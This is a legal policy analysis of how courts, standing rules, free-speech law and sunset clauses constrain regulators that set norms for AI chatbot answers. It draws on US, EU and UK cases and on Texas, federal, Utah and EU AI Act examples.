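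In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that NHTSA had clearly erred by not considering whether to require airbags if detachable belts were the problem. The Court said that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", but that a court may not replace the agency's judgement with its own. NHTSA therefore had to reconsider, and the government issued a new requirement in 1984.

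The justices disagreed about the role of politics in an agency's decisions. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for himself and three other justices, thought a change of president was a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reassess the costs and benefits of its rules. On that view, a regulator could revise a norm on how chatbots discuss abortion partly because the country had elected a new president, provided it stayed within its statute and the evidence.

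*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) is relevant to AI behaviour norms because it concerned offensive language on television. Broadcasters challenged a tougher policy on isolated swear words, and the Supreme Court upheld it by five votes to four. The FCC had to acknowledge that it was changing its policy and give good reasons, but it did not have to prove that the new policy was better than the old one. It also did not need a study of how swearing affects children, because such a study would be nearly impossible to run. Three years later, the Court threw out the FCC's findings against the broadcasters because they had not had fair notice of the new policy. A regulator may therefore act on a judgement that cannot be tested, but it may not punish a developer under a standard the developer could not have known about.

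### Who decides what the statute means

Regulators also have to interpret the laws that give them their powers. From 1984 until 2024, US courts followed the *Chevron* doctrine, accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, counts more than 18,000 citations of *Chevron* in those 40 years.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the *Chevron* doctrine. A federal agency had required some herring boats to carry observers who checked for overfishing, and to pay for them, at a cost it estimated at up to $710 a day. The statute allowed observers but did not say whether these boats had to pay. Six justices held that courts must decide for themselves what a statute means. Under *Skidmore*, a 1944 case, they may still give weight to an agency's view if they find it persuasive. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts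 Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* (2025) reports that appeals courts soon began to differ over how much weight to give.

*Loper Bright* did not change the *State Farm* test. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) distinguishes whether an agency has the legal authority it claims from whether its policy reasons are good enough. Congress can also expressly give an agency discretion, and judges then check only that the agency has stayed within its limits and reasoned properly.

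The scope of judicial review of an AI norms body depends heavily on the wording of its founding statute. If Congress told the body to prevent "misleading" answers, a judge would decide whether a one-sided answer about assisted dying is misleading. The judge would have much less to decide if Congress told it to make the rules it considers appropriate for presenting contested moral questions. But similarly wide discretion tempted legislators to interfere with the FTC over children's advertising.

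### Limited review and full appeals

EU judges describe their scrutiny of complex economic assessments as limited, but *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005) shows that a regulator can still lose. The European Commission had blocked a merger between Tetra Laval, which dominated carton packaging, and Sidel, which made machines for plastic bottles, because it predicted that the merged company would use its strength in cartons to win bottle customers. The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission had some room for judgement, but said judges must check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion. The Commission lost because its evidence did not meet this standard.

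English judicial review traditionally leaves regulators more freedom. The classic case is *Associated Provincial Picture Houses v Wednesbury Corporation* (1947), in which a town let a cinema open on Sundays only if it kept out children under 15. The Court of Appeal refused to intervene, saying it would do so only if no reasonable council could have imposed the condition. Modern judges look more closely, especially when a decision affects fundamental rights, but they still do not overturn a decision just because they disagree with it.

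In a full appeal on the merits, unlike in judicial review, a tribunal decides whether the regulator was right. In 2010 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, ordered the broadcaster Sky to offer its main sports channels to rivals at set prices. The Competition Appeal Tribunal heard the evidence again and concluded in 2012 that Ofcom had misread Sky's negotiations with those rivals and that its main concern was therefore unfounded. The litigation continued for years. In 2017 Parliament replaced the merits test in appeals against Ofcom's telecoms decisions with the narrower test used in judicial review.

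A merits appeal suits a fine, because a tribunal can decide whether a developer broke a norm, but it does not suit a challenge to the norm itself. A merits appeal against the rule on competing views would require judges to choose the "main" views on assisted dying, and they have no better claim to do so than the regulator.

### How often regulators win

The largest study of *Chevron* in the US appeals courts comes from the law professors Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker. They read 1,330 opinions from 2003 to 2013 and recorded what happened to 1,558 agency interpretations of statutes. The courts upheld 71% of them. A review of the study on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss new scholarship, gives the success rates by standard:

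| How the court treated the agency's reading | Agency success rate |
|---|---|
| *Chevron* deference | 77.3% |
| *Skidmore* (weight if persuasive) | 56.0% |
| No deference | 38.5% |

The differences do not measure the effect of deference alone, because judges who already agreed with an agency may have been quicker to apply *Chevron*. The study also covers only opinions that cited the case and only questions of legal meaning.

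Goodwin and Holm's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era*, written for the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favours strong regulation, is the most useful count of agency wins since *Loper Bright*. It reports that agencies won on the meaning of their statutes in 57% of the cases studied, against about 70% under *Chevron*. They won most often when judges found that Congress had meant to give them discretion, and least often when judges thought the statute was clear. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), which supports the ruling and gives the period studied as 14 months, treats the fall as what the Court intended.

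Others doubt that much has changed. Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* quotes Lindsay Clayton, a Justice Department tax lawyer, as saying that agencies' success rate had held steady at around 60%. The disagreement may come mostly from which cases are compared. Most of the rules in these early cases were also written when officials expected courts to defer to them. If agencies now write more cautious rules, their success rate could recover even though the courts are constraining them more.

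European figures are harder to compare with those from the American studies because success means something different. The economists Kai Hüschelrath and Florian Smuda studied which firms appealed and which won lower fines among 467 groups of firms that the European Commission had found to be in 88 cartels between 2000 and 2012. A firm can lose on whether it joined a cartel and still get its fine cut. Still, the largest cases show that limited review can overturn large fines. Between 2022 and 2024, EU courts annulled the Commission's fines on Intel (€1.06 billion), Qualcomm (€997 million) and Google's AdSense business (€1.49 billion), but upheld almost all of its €4.34 billion fine over Google's Android system.

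None of these studies covers norms for what a speaker may say. Their results also depend on which disputes reach judgment, and most disputes over AI guidance probably never will.

Judges' politics may matter more when courts do not defer to regulators. In a 2018 article with Christina Boyd, Barnett and Walker found that *Chevron* had reduced partisan differences between panels of judges but had not removed them. American judges who interpret a vague statute on "misleading" chatbot answers without deferring to the regulator may therefore divide along party lines.

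### Guidance, codes and standards

Regulators that shape AI behaviour often use documents that courts may refuse to review. Judges in each legal system have found partial solutions.

In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice refused to consider Belgium's request to annul a Commission recommendation on online gambling, because recommendations are not binding. Three years later, it ruled on guidelines from the European Banking Authority, an EU regulator. The French banking federation had challenged them after the French supervisor said it would follow them. The court again said that nobody could bring a direct action to annul the guidelines, but that a French court could ask it whether they were valid. It then examined whether the authority had stayed within its powers.

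English judges consider what a body does, as well as its legal form, when deciding whether they can review it. In *Datafin* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that it could review the Takeover Panel, a private body with no statutory powers that in practice governed company takeovers. A private organisation whose code every AI developer had to follow in practice might be open to review on the same basis. English courts can also review government guidance, but since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling the claimant usually has to show that the guidance tells people to do something unlawful, not just that it is unwise or slanted.

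The EU relies heavily on harmonised standards, which are technical specifications written by private standards organisations at the Commission's request. Under the AI Act, a developer that follows one is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers, once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A developer may comply in another way, but must then prove that its method is good enough.

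Two rulings have brought these standards closer to law. *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016) concerned crushed stone that had cracked the floors and ceilings of a youth centre in Dublin. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such material. The Court of Justice held that the standard was part of EU law, so the court could interpret it even though a private body had written it. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two campaign groups wanted free access to standards, including several on toy safety. The Commission had refused, partly because the standards organisations sell copies. The court held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people need to know the rules they live under.

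Neither case decided whether a court can annul a standard because its drafters ignored evidence. A claimant might instead challenge the Commission's decision to publish a reference to the standard, but the Commission could reply that it had left the technical choices to others. If a committee of engineers and company representatives defined a "balanced" answer in a harmonised standard, users could now demand to read the definition, but they could not easily make anyone justify it in court.

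The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is hard to challenge in court. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. A developer that signs has little basis for a complaint because it chose to do so, while one that refuses may get more requests for information from the AI Office. The first document that a judge can fully review may be a Commission decision to fine a company. By then, other developers will already have trained their models to follow the code.

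### Could anyone challenge the FTC's statement?

A lawsuit against the FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy would fail while the statement remained a proposal, because the FTC had not finished deciding. It might also fail after adoption, because the FTC could argue that the statement only describes how the agency reads the law and so has no legal consequences of its own.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, which oppose the FTC's statement, argue persuasively that a policy statement imposes no duties and cannot override a state law. Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, adds that courts presume Congress did not mean to displace state law unless it clearly said so. But the stronger these arguments are, the harder it is to persuade a judge that the statement has injured anyone, because a state that wants to keep its AI law can go on enforcing it and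 answer the FTC's theory if a developer raises it in court.

To get around this, the groups rely on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of publications it considered objectionable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers visited one distributor to ask what it had done in response, and it stopped selling the books. The commission said it was only giving advice, but the Supreme Court ruled against it. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously confirmed that officials may not use threats against intermediaries to suppress speech.

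These cases allow a claimant to challenge informal pressure, but their facts were stronger. Rhode Island named particular books and sent the police, whereas the FTC has described a general theory and a hypothetical developer. A claimant would have a stronger case against a letter that asked a named company to change particular answers.

Otherwise, a developer has to wait until the FTC takes action against it. A judge would then decide what the FTC Act means, as *Loper Bright* requires, and might give the statement some weight. TechFreedom's *FTC's AI Policy Statement No Substitute for Rulemaking* argued that taking public comments can increase that weight, because it suggests careful consideration. The International Center for Law & Economics expects courts to give guidance of this kind little deference.

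The FTC would also need the evidence that its proposal lacked. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law cites surveys in which many Americans distrust AI, which counts against a theory that depends on trust. ICLE quotes warnings that AI can make mistakes from the terms or policies of six providers, including OpenAI's admission that accuracy "will never reach 100%". A judge might give little weight to small print, but the FTC would have to explain why users had ignored it.

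Few developers will want to be the test case, because an investigation is expensive and most companies can avoid one by changing a model or adding a disclosure. BCLP described policy statements as normally the "least binding" form of guidance, but still advised clients to review their AI tools, algorithms and disclosures.

### Free speech limits

A norm with a clear legal basis, good evidence and a fair procedure can still be unlawful because it interferes with free speech. American courts are especially strict about such interference.

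*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media companies could remove or demote posts. Politicians in both states believed the companies were suppressing conservatives. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion explained that a company expresses itself when it chooses and arranges other people's posts in a feed, and that Texas could not interfere to improve the mix. She wrote that it is not the government's job to decide "the right balance of private expression".

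*Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) argues that the FTC cannot police claims of objectivity without policing objectivity itself. It cites a 2004 petition that asked the FTC to investigate Fox News for its slogan "Fair and Balanced". The agency's Republican chairman, Timothy Muris, declined because he could not assess the slogan without assessing the news. Encyclopedias promised impartiality for a century, and the FTC brought no case against them for bias in that time.

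The FTC would probably reply, as Arnold & Porter anticipates, that it is regulating misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect. This reply works for claims that anyone can check. For example, the FTC has taken action against a company that overstated how accurately its tool could detect AI-written text, and few people would call that censorship. But the reply does not answer the Cato Institute's objection that nobody can check a promise to be "truth-seeking".

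#### Broadcasting and the press

The rule on competing views resembles the American fairness doctrine. For almost 40 years, until it abandoned the doctrine in 1987, the FCC required radio and television stations to cover important public issues and give opposing sides a fair hearing. The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), mainly because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted to broadcast. But in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court unanimously struck down a Florida law that gave election candidates a right of reply in newspapers, although the state argued that a few owners controlled the press.

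A binding federal version of the rule would probably fail in the United States, however well the regulator explained it. The Supreme Court rejected an argument based on concentrated newspaper ownership in *Tornillo*, and *Moody* relies on that decision. A supporter of the rule could compare chatbots to broadcasting, since only a handful of companies can afford to train the best models, but the scarcity in broadcasting was a physical shortage of frequencies.

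European courts allow more regulation of speech. In *NIT v. Moldova* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights weighed the aim of a rule requiring balanced political news against the harm to a television channel that had lost its licence for repeatedly breaking it. The court found no breach of the right to free expression, partly because the channel could still publish online. Broadcasters are an imperfect comparison for chatbots, but a European court might accept a rule requiring chatbots to present competing views if the penalties were mild and the developer could still state its own conclusion.

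#### State and private bodies

The First Amendment restricts the government but not private organisations. If an industry association required its members' chatbots to present competing views, a member that disagreed could leave but would have no constitutional claim. If a federal regulator imposed the same requirement, companies could challenge it immediately. The difference narrows if officials threaten companies that refuse to join the association, or if a statute makes membership compulsory.

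In the United States, free speech law gives officials a reason to leave norms about contested subjects to private bodies, which do not have to respond to significant public comments, appear before Congress or satisfy the *State Farm* test. Developers and users are protected from a government that wants to control political speech, but they lose the usual ways to challenge the bodies that write the norms.

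### Whether AI output is speech

All of this assumes that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot says. ICLE argues that it does because a developer exercises editorial judgement when it selects training data, trains the model and sets policies for its answers. It compares chatbots to search engines, whose results several federal courts have protected. In a 2023 article, the law professors Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson emphasised the audience's right to receive information, which the Supreme Court has long recognised. A user may therefore have a claim even if the machine has no rights and its developer never thought about the answer.

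Peter Salib, another law professor, argued in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a developer whose model can say almost anything is not communicating anything in particular. On this view, an answer that nobody wrote, chose or foresaw is not anyone's expression, and the government may regulate it like other risky products. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the majority but similarly wondered whether a company that hands its decisions about posts to an AI tool is still making an expressive choice.

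One of the few courts to consider directly whether a chatbot's output is speech left the question open. In 2024 a mother sued the chatbot company Character Technologies over her teenage son's suicide. The next year a federal judge in Florida said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The companies involved later agreed to settle.

Salib's argument is stronger for answers that surprise the developer than for answers that follow a written specification. If OpenAI or Anthropic tells its model how to discuss abortion, and a regulator orders a different approach, the regulator is overriding a human decision about expression. The listeners' argument applies to both kinds of answer, so it is harder to rebut, though a right to receive information need not include a right to receive it from a machine that misleads people.

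The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, takes a middle position. It treats specifications and rules about a chatbot's tone and content as editorial decisions, but it considers using AI to reject job applicants or tenants to be conduct that the government may regulate. It cites a case in which a federal court in California let a man pursue discrimination claims against Workday after employers using its screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs.

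These distinctions give different results for different norms:

| Norm from a US federal body | Likely treatment in court |
|---|---|
| Hiring tools may not discriminate by race | Probably lawful, because it regulates conduct |
| Chatbots must disclose that they are machines | Probably lawful, because the disclosure is factual |
| Developers must publish their system prompts | Uncertain; the text already exists, but it may be protected speech |
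| Developers must disclose their "ideological objectives" | Probably unlawful, because they would have to adopt the government's description of their views |
| Models sold to federal agencies must be politically neutral | Often lawful, because the government is choosing what it buys |
| All chatbots must present the main competing views | Probably unlawful if courts treat the answers as speech |

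Compulsory disclosure is the most practical option for a federal regulator, but it has limits. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest that standard "model cards", which list technical facts about a model like a nutrition label for food, would probably be safer. They consider tests of model behaviour too unreliable to make compulsory yet, because research has found persistent flaws in how well the tests measure what they are meant to.

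### The competing-views rule in court

Suppose a European legislature gives an AI norms body the power to help users "understand contested moral and political questions", and the body adopts the rule on competing views. A developer sues within the time limit, and the judges accept that the rule is binding.

The developer's complaint about procedure is that the draft covered every contested question, but the final version excluded "settled facts". Nobody had a chance to comment on who would decide what was settled. If the judges agree that this was unfair, they can annul the exclusion or order another consultation.

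The challenger also disputes the evidence. For a third of the answers in the regulator's tests, graders disagreed about whether the answer was balanced, and the regulator did not mention this in its published reasons. Without deciding which graders were right, the judges can ask whether such unreliable results can support the conclusion that models were one-sided. The EU's court asked this kind of question in *Tetra Laval*.

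The third argument is that the regulator has exceeded its legal mandate. It has applied the rule to a chatbot's conversation with a dying patient who asks for help with her own decision, but the developer says that the statute covers public debates, not personal medical advice. In a similar British case in 2025, the High Court quashed Ofcom's findings that GB News, a television channel, had broken a rule against politicians presenting news programmes. Ofcom had applied the rule to current affairs programmes, a separate category in its own code. The judge did not have to decide whether politicians ought to present the news.

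Finally, the developer argues that a chatbot should give its best answer to a moral question, not a list of opinions. The court should not decide whether that is right, but it can enforce the regulator's duty to be consistent. If the regulator cannot explain why it treats assisted dying, but not gambling, as contested, it could comply by treating both topics as contested or neither, and the court would have to accept either choice.

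A developer's win in court may change little, since the regulator can adopt the same rule two years later with better tests and a longer explanation. Judicial review protects people better from a regulator's carelessness and abuse of power than from rules based on values they do not share.

### Whether users should be able to sue

Developers can usually show that a binding norm affects them, because they have to change their models or risk a fine. However, they cannot always be relied on to defend their users, because complying often costs less than going to court, and a large developer may even welcome a norm that smaller rivals find expensive.

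American users would struggle to sue over norms for AI behaviour. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), five social media users and two states claimed that federal officials had pressed companies to remove posts, many of them about Covid-19. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that they lacked standing. The companies had their own reasons to remove posts, so the claimants could not show that official pressure had caused particular removals or would cause more. The Court also held that people could not sue as listeners merely because someone else's post had been removed. A chatbot user would have to show how the model would have answered without the norm, which even its developer may not know.

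There are good reasons to keep the conditions for bringing a case strict. Almost everyone who uses a chatbot could claim to dislike some norm, and well-funded campaigns would choose sympathetic users and friendly judges. Courts would spend their time on political arguments that the losing side had already made in the legislature. The regulator might also avoid useful norms that were likely to attract a lawsuit.

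If only developers can sue, courts may never review a norm that suits both developers and the regulator. For example, a regulator might privately encourage developers to make their models describe government ministers more politely. The developers would have little reason to object, and users would not know why the answers were flattering.

Legislatures could let a limited group of organisations, such as consumer bodies, civil liberties groups and associations of disabled people, sue on users' behalf. England's "sufficient interest" test already permits something close to this. Legal costs are often the bigger obstacle, because the loser normally pays the winner's costs as well as their own. In environmental cases, English rules normally cap what a losing claimant owes the other side at £5,000 for an individual and £10,000 for an organisation, and a legislature could extend this cap to challenges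 to AI behaviour norms.

Britain also lets approved consumer groups submit a "super-complaint" about a market, and the regulator must publish a reasoned reply within 90 days. A similar procedure for AI behaviour norms would help users who cannot prove an individual injury. The group would ask why a norm existed and how it had affected models' answers, and a court could review the regulator's reply.

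Congress has less freedom because the Constitution requires plaintiffs to show an injury, and the Supreme Court decides what counts as one. But in *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Court let voters sue the federal election regulator because its decision had deprived them of information they said the law entitled them to see. Later rulings have made such claims harder to bring, but still possible. Congress could therefore require an AI norms body to publish its letters to developers and its tests of models before and after each norm, and give users a right to that material. A user could then sue to obtain the letter requesting the norm about ministers, even if she lacked standing to challenge the norm itself.

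## Sunset and reauthorization clauses

A sunset clause ends a body, a power or a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it in a vote called a reauthorization. The clause forces a decision even if no one complains, whereas courts act only when someone sues, and few users will ever know that a norm has changed a chatbot's answers.

### What can expire

Legislators can set an end date for a whole regulator, for one of its powers or for a single rule. Texas sets end dates for most of its state agencies. Congress set one for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC)'s power to auction radio frequencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Communications Commission* (2024), that power expired on 9 March 2023, and the FCC kept its other duties but could not hold new auctions. In Australia, most regulations lapse after about ten years unless the government remakes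 them.

Other clauses only require someone to review a law and report on it, and the law stays in force even if the report is late or damning. The easiest way to tell the types apart is to ask what happens if legislators do nothing.

| What the clause does | Example | If legislators do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ends a body | Utah's AI office, on 1 July 2027 | The office loses its legal basis |
| Ends a delegated power | The FCC's power to hold auctions | The agency survives but cannot use the power |
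| Ends a rule | Most Australian regulations | The rule lapses unless the government remakes it |
| Sets a term that renews itself | Article 97 of the EU's AI Act | The power continues for another term |
| Requires a review | Article 112 of the AI Act | Everything continues |

### The Texas process

Texas passed its Sunset Act in 1977, a year after Colorado adopted the first such law. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *What does “Sunset” mean?*, scandals had damaged trust in government at the time. A Texas agency's founding law now normally sets a date when the agency will cease to exist unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, usually for another 12 years.

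The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes the review process. The leaders of the two legislative chambers appoint the commission's 12 members: five senators, five representatives and two members of the public. More than a year before its expiry date, the agency submits a self-evaluation with performance data and a list of problems. The commission's staff then investigate. They first ask whether Texas still needs the agency, then examine its efficiency, its handling of complaints and its use of public comments. They also ask whether a regulator's performance measures are any good. People can talk to the staff in confidence at this stage, and the staff do not share those comments even with the commission's members.

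The staff publish a report with recommendations. The agency responds at a public hearing, where anyone may testify, and the commission votes on its own recommendations at a later meeting. These go into a bill, which both chambers can amend and the governor can veto. If no bill becomes law, the agency may take up to a year to wind up its business, unless legislators move its work to another agency.

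The schedule covers 134 agencies and other bodies, with an average of 22 reviews every two years until 2037. Most courts and universities are exempt. A few bodies, including river authorities, undergo reviews but cannot be abolished this way.

The commission refuses to intervene in individual complaints or legal cases, so a company that has lost a case before an agency cannot use the review as an appeal. An AI norms body would need the same protection. Reviewers could ask how the body decides which questions count as contested, but could not tell it to drop an investigation of a particular developer.

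### Results in Texas and other states

Texas has carried out 603 reviews since 1977, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. The legislature abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright and merged or transferred another 54. Since 2001 it has enacted 80% of the commission's recommendations. In practice, a Texas sunset review is mostly a way to amend the law governing an agency on a regular schedule.

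The commission produced these figures itself, and it has an interest in looking useful. Legislators hold ten of its 12 seats, so it may avoid recommendations that the legislature would reject. It credits the process with $1.1 billion in savings and revenue since 1985, but some of this is forecast. The $135 million it reported for 2025 depends on an estimate that one change to prison rehabilitation programmes will save more than $147 million over five years, partly offset by costs elsewhere. Nobody can say how many of the 42 abolished bodies would have closed anyway.

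The Texas Lottery Commission is the most recent body to close. Reviewers found that it had been passive in important parts of its job, and in 2025 the legislature passed neither of two bills to continue it. The commission closed on 1 September. Legislators moved the lottery to the state's licensing department and gave the lottery its own expiry date in 2029.

Such transfers would be risky for an AI norms body. If its functions passed to an ordinary government department, a minister could write norms on how chatbots discuss abortion, and the legislature would have ended the regulator's independence without having to say so.

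Legislators can also use an expiry date to win concessions on unrelated issues. In 2017 Texas needed a bill to keep five licensing boards from expiring, including the one that licenses doctors. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presided over the state Senate, would not let the bill through unless the House acted on property taxes and on a proposal to restrict which bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor had to call a special session, where legislators renewed the boards and the bathroom proposal failed.

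Interest groups attach their own measures to sunset bills because these bills "must pass". The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, believes this has enlarged the government that the sunset process was supposed to shrink, and it wants the commission to concentrate on abolishing things.

By 1981, 36 states had passed sunset laws, but by 1990 about a third of them had repealed or suspended theirs, often because the reviews took a lot of staff time and closed few important agencies.

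When an agency does close, legislators may not look at the subject again for years. Colorado let its funeral board lapse in 1983, and by 2024 it was the only state that did not license funeral directors. Legislators restored licensing that year, after investigators had found about 190 decaying bodies in a funeral business's building. Licensing might not have prevented this, but sunset clauses make legislators review regulation only before it lapses, not afterwards.

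### Federal programmes that outlive their authorization

The US Congress routinely lets authorizations expire without renewing them, usually with no visible effect. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counted 1,447 authorizations that had expired before the 2026 financial year began. Congress had still provided $494 billion for activities under 512 of them. Another 308 were due to expire during the year.

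A programme can continue after its authorization of appropriations expires because a separate enabling law creates the agency and gives it powers, normally permanently. The authorization only guides Congress on how much money to provide, often for a few years. House and Senate rules can block money for a programme without a current authorization, but members often waive them, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress may lawfully fund such a programme.

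According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024*, 49% of the expired authorizations had lapsed at least ten years earlier, the oldest in 1980. Twenty-four laws accounted for $470 billion of the $516 billion appropriated that year for activities whose authorizations had expired. The office warns that its analysts have to use judgement in matching appropriations to old authorizations, so small changes from year to year mean little.

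Some independent regulators also have lapsed authorizations. In 2021, Fox News reported that Congress had last authorized the Federal Trade Commission in 1998 and that the Federal Election Commission's authorization had expired in 1981. The FTC was still able to propose a policy on AI accuracy in 2026.

When an authorization expires without renewal, legislators lose an occasion for scrutiny, because a committee has to look at a programme to renew it. But an expiry date that nobody enforces puts little pressure on an agency. To create a strong sunset for an AI norms body, Congress would have to write into law that the body's power to make norms ends on a set date. Authorizing its budget for five years would not be enough.

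The FCC's power to auction radio frequencies lapsed for more than two years, until Congress restored it in July 2025. Hardly anyone in Congress wanted to abolish the auctions, which by the end of 2023 had raised more than $233.5 billion for the government at a cost of less than $2.5 billion. The power lapsed because members could not agree on which military frequencies to sell and how to spend the proceeds.

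### How an expiry date shifts power

Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how tightly the law governs what chatbots say on contested questions. At 0, developers may do as they like, and at 100 the regulator prescribes the answers. The legislature's median member, whose vote decides whether a bill gets a majority, wants 40. The president, who can veto bills, wants 70. The regulator has set its norm at 65. Each politician prefers whichever norm is closest to their own position.

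Without a sunset clause, the norm stays in force. The legislature would like to lower it towards 40, but the president would veto any such bill because it would move policy further from 70, the president's preferred level. The same is true of any norm between 40 and 70, because any change that one side prefers is worse for the other. The regulator can therefore set a norm anywhere in that range without legislation overturning it, and much of its independence depends on this.

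The effect of a sunset clause depends on the reversion point, which is the state of affairs that follows if nobody renews the norm. If consumer law and an industry code would still apply, the reversion point might be 30. In an up-or-down vote, legislators can only renew the norm at 65 or let it die. The norm is 25 away from what the median member wants and the reversion point is only 10 away, so the norm lapses. The president would much rather keep it, but he can only veto a bill that legislators have passed, and they have passed none.

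If legislators can amend the norm as they renew it, they move it to 40. The president accepts because 40 is 30 away from his position and a lapse is 40 away. He might hold out for a slightly higher number, since the median member would also prefer anything up to 50 to a lapse.

If no other rule applies when a norm expires, the reversion point is 0. In an up-or-down vote, a majority that prefers 40 will then renew a norm set at 65 unchanged, because 65 is closer to 40 than 0 is.

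| Arrangement | Choice that decides the outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No sunset clause | The president vetoes any reduction | 65 |
| Reversion point 30, up-or-down vote | Legislators prefer 30 to 65 | 30 |
| Reversion point 30, amendments allowed | The president prefers 40 to 30 | 40 |
| Reversion point 0, up-or-down vote | Legislators prefer 65 to 0 | 65 |
| Reversion point 0, amendments allowed | The president prefers 40 to 0 | 40 |

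A harsh fallback thus protects the regulator in an up-or-down vote. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal developed this argument in the late 1970s and tested it on school budgets in Oregon, where voters could only accept or reject the school board's proposal. Boards could win larger budgets where the fallback was too small to keep the schools open.

An up-or-down vote can also leave both the median member and the president worse off than necessary. If the reversion point is 30, the norm lapses even though both would have preferred 40.

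A sunset clause shifts power from the regulator and the president to the legislature, which can then end a norm without the president's agreement. This could matter a great deal to Congress after *Trump v. Slaughter*. A president who controls a federal commission can have it write the norm he wants and then veto any bill to change it. If the commission's power has an expiry date, Congress can end that power by not renewing it.

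### What the regulator does before the date

A regulator that can predict a reauthorization vote is likely to adjust its norms beforehand. For example, suppose a norm reverts to 30 if it is not renewed, and the median member will renew anything up to 50 in an up-or-down vote. A regulator that believes 65 is right can then get at most 50 renewed. It may well adopt that level years before the vote, and its published reasons will probably not mention the vote. The EU's Court of Justice worried about the same kind of "prior compliance" in the German data protection case.

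With a reversion point of 0, legislators would renew any norm up to 80, so the regulator has no reason to lower its norm from 65. It also has little reason to do so if legislators can amend freely, because they will move the norm to about 40 whatever it does. The power to amend gives legislators the final say over the norm's content on the expiry date, while an up-or-down vote can influence that content throughout the years before.

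The example assumes that politicians know each other's positions and care only about this one norm, so they always reach the best available deal. The two-year gap in the FCC's auctions shows that real politicians do not always reach one. The example also leaves out the regulator's uncertainty and its choice of timing. A regulator that is unsure where the median member stands may retreat further than it has to. It may also save its least popular decisions for the first year after a renewal, when the next vote is far away.

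Most norms will not interest most legislators. A requirement that chatbots disclose that they are machines would probably pass any renewal vote easily, so the regulator could ignore the sunset date. Renewal votes put pressure on the regulator over norms about abortion, climate change or the governing party, and those norms are the reason for making it independent.

### Utah's AI office

Utah created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 under an act due to be repealed on 1 May 2025, and legislators have already renewed the office once. It is a public AI body but not an independent regulator, because it belongs to the state's Department of Commerce, whose executive director appoints its head.

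StateScoop's *Utah opens AI policy office, learning lab* says the office aims to help AI companies overcome regulatory burdens while protecting the public. Its main tool is the "regulatory mitigation agreement", which lets a company use an AI system despite a state law that might otherwise prevent it, or face smaller fines while testing the system. The office can require participating companies to make disclosures to consumers, and it may publish public guidance about AI. This gives it some influence on what chatbots tell people, but it does not set norms for how they answer contested questions.

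The only change made by the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) was to postpone the repeal to 1 July 2027. The office had been open for less than a year, so there was little to review. The new date appears in the Utah Legislature's *63I-2-213 Repeal dates* (2025), a list of laws and their repeal dates.

Legislators then rewrote much of the office's law without changing its repeal date. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) took effect on 6 May 2026. An agreement with a company can last 12 months, and the office may now extend it twice instead of once, so a trial can run for three years. The office must also report its agreements every year to a legislative committee. The bill passed 69 to 0 in the House and 28 to 0 in the Senate, according to the Better Utah Institute, which tracks state bills.

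An agreement signed in the spring of 2027 could outlast the office that signed it, and the 2026 bill has no rule for agreements still running on the repeal date. A company planning a three-year trial therefore has to guess whether the legislature will renew the office in its early 2027 session, though the unanimous votes suggest that it will.

Utah has no equivalent of the Texas commission that must investigate before the vote. The Utah office's annual report is useful but not independent, because the office writes it. The 2025 extension shows that without an independent review, a sunset clause can result in nothing more than a later expiry date.

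### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission power to adopt delegated acts, which fill in or update less essential parts of a law without a new vote of the full legislature. Under Article 97, most of these powers last five years from 1 August 2024. A 2026 amendment added two more, which last five years from 27 July 2026.

The five-year term is a weak limit on the Commission's powers because it renews automatically for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects at least three months before it ends. Inaction leaves the current arrangement in place, which favours the Commission.

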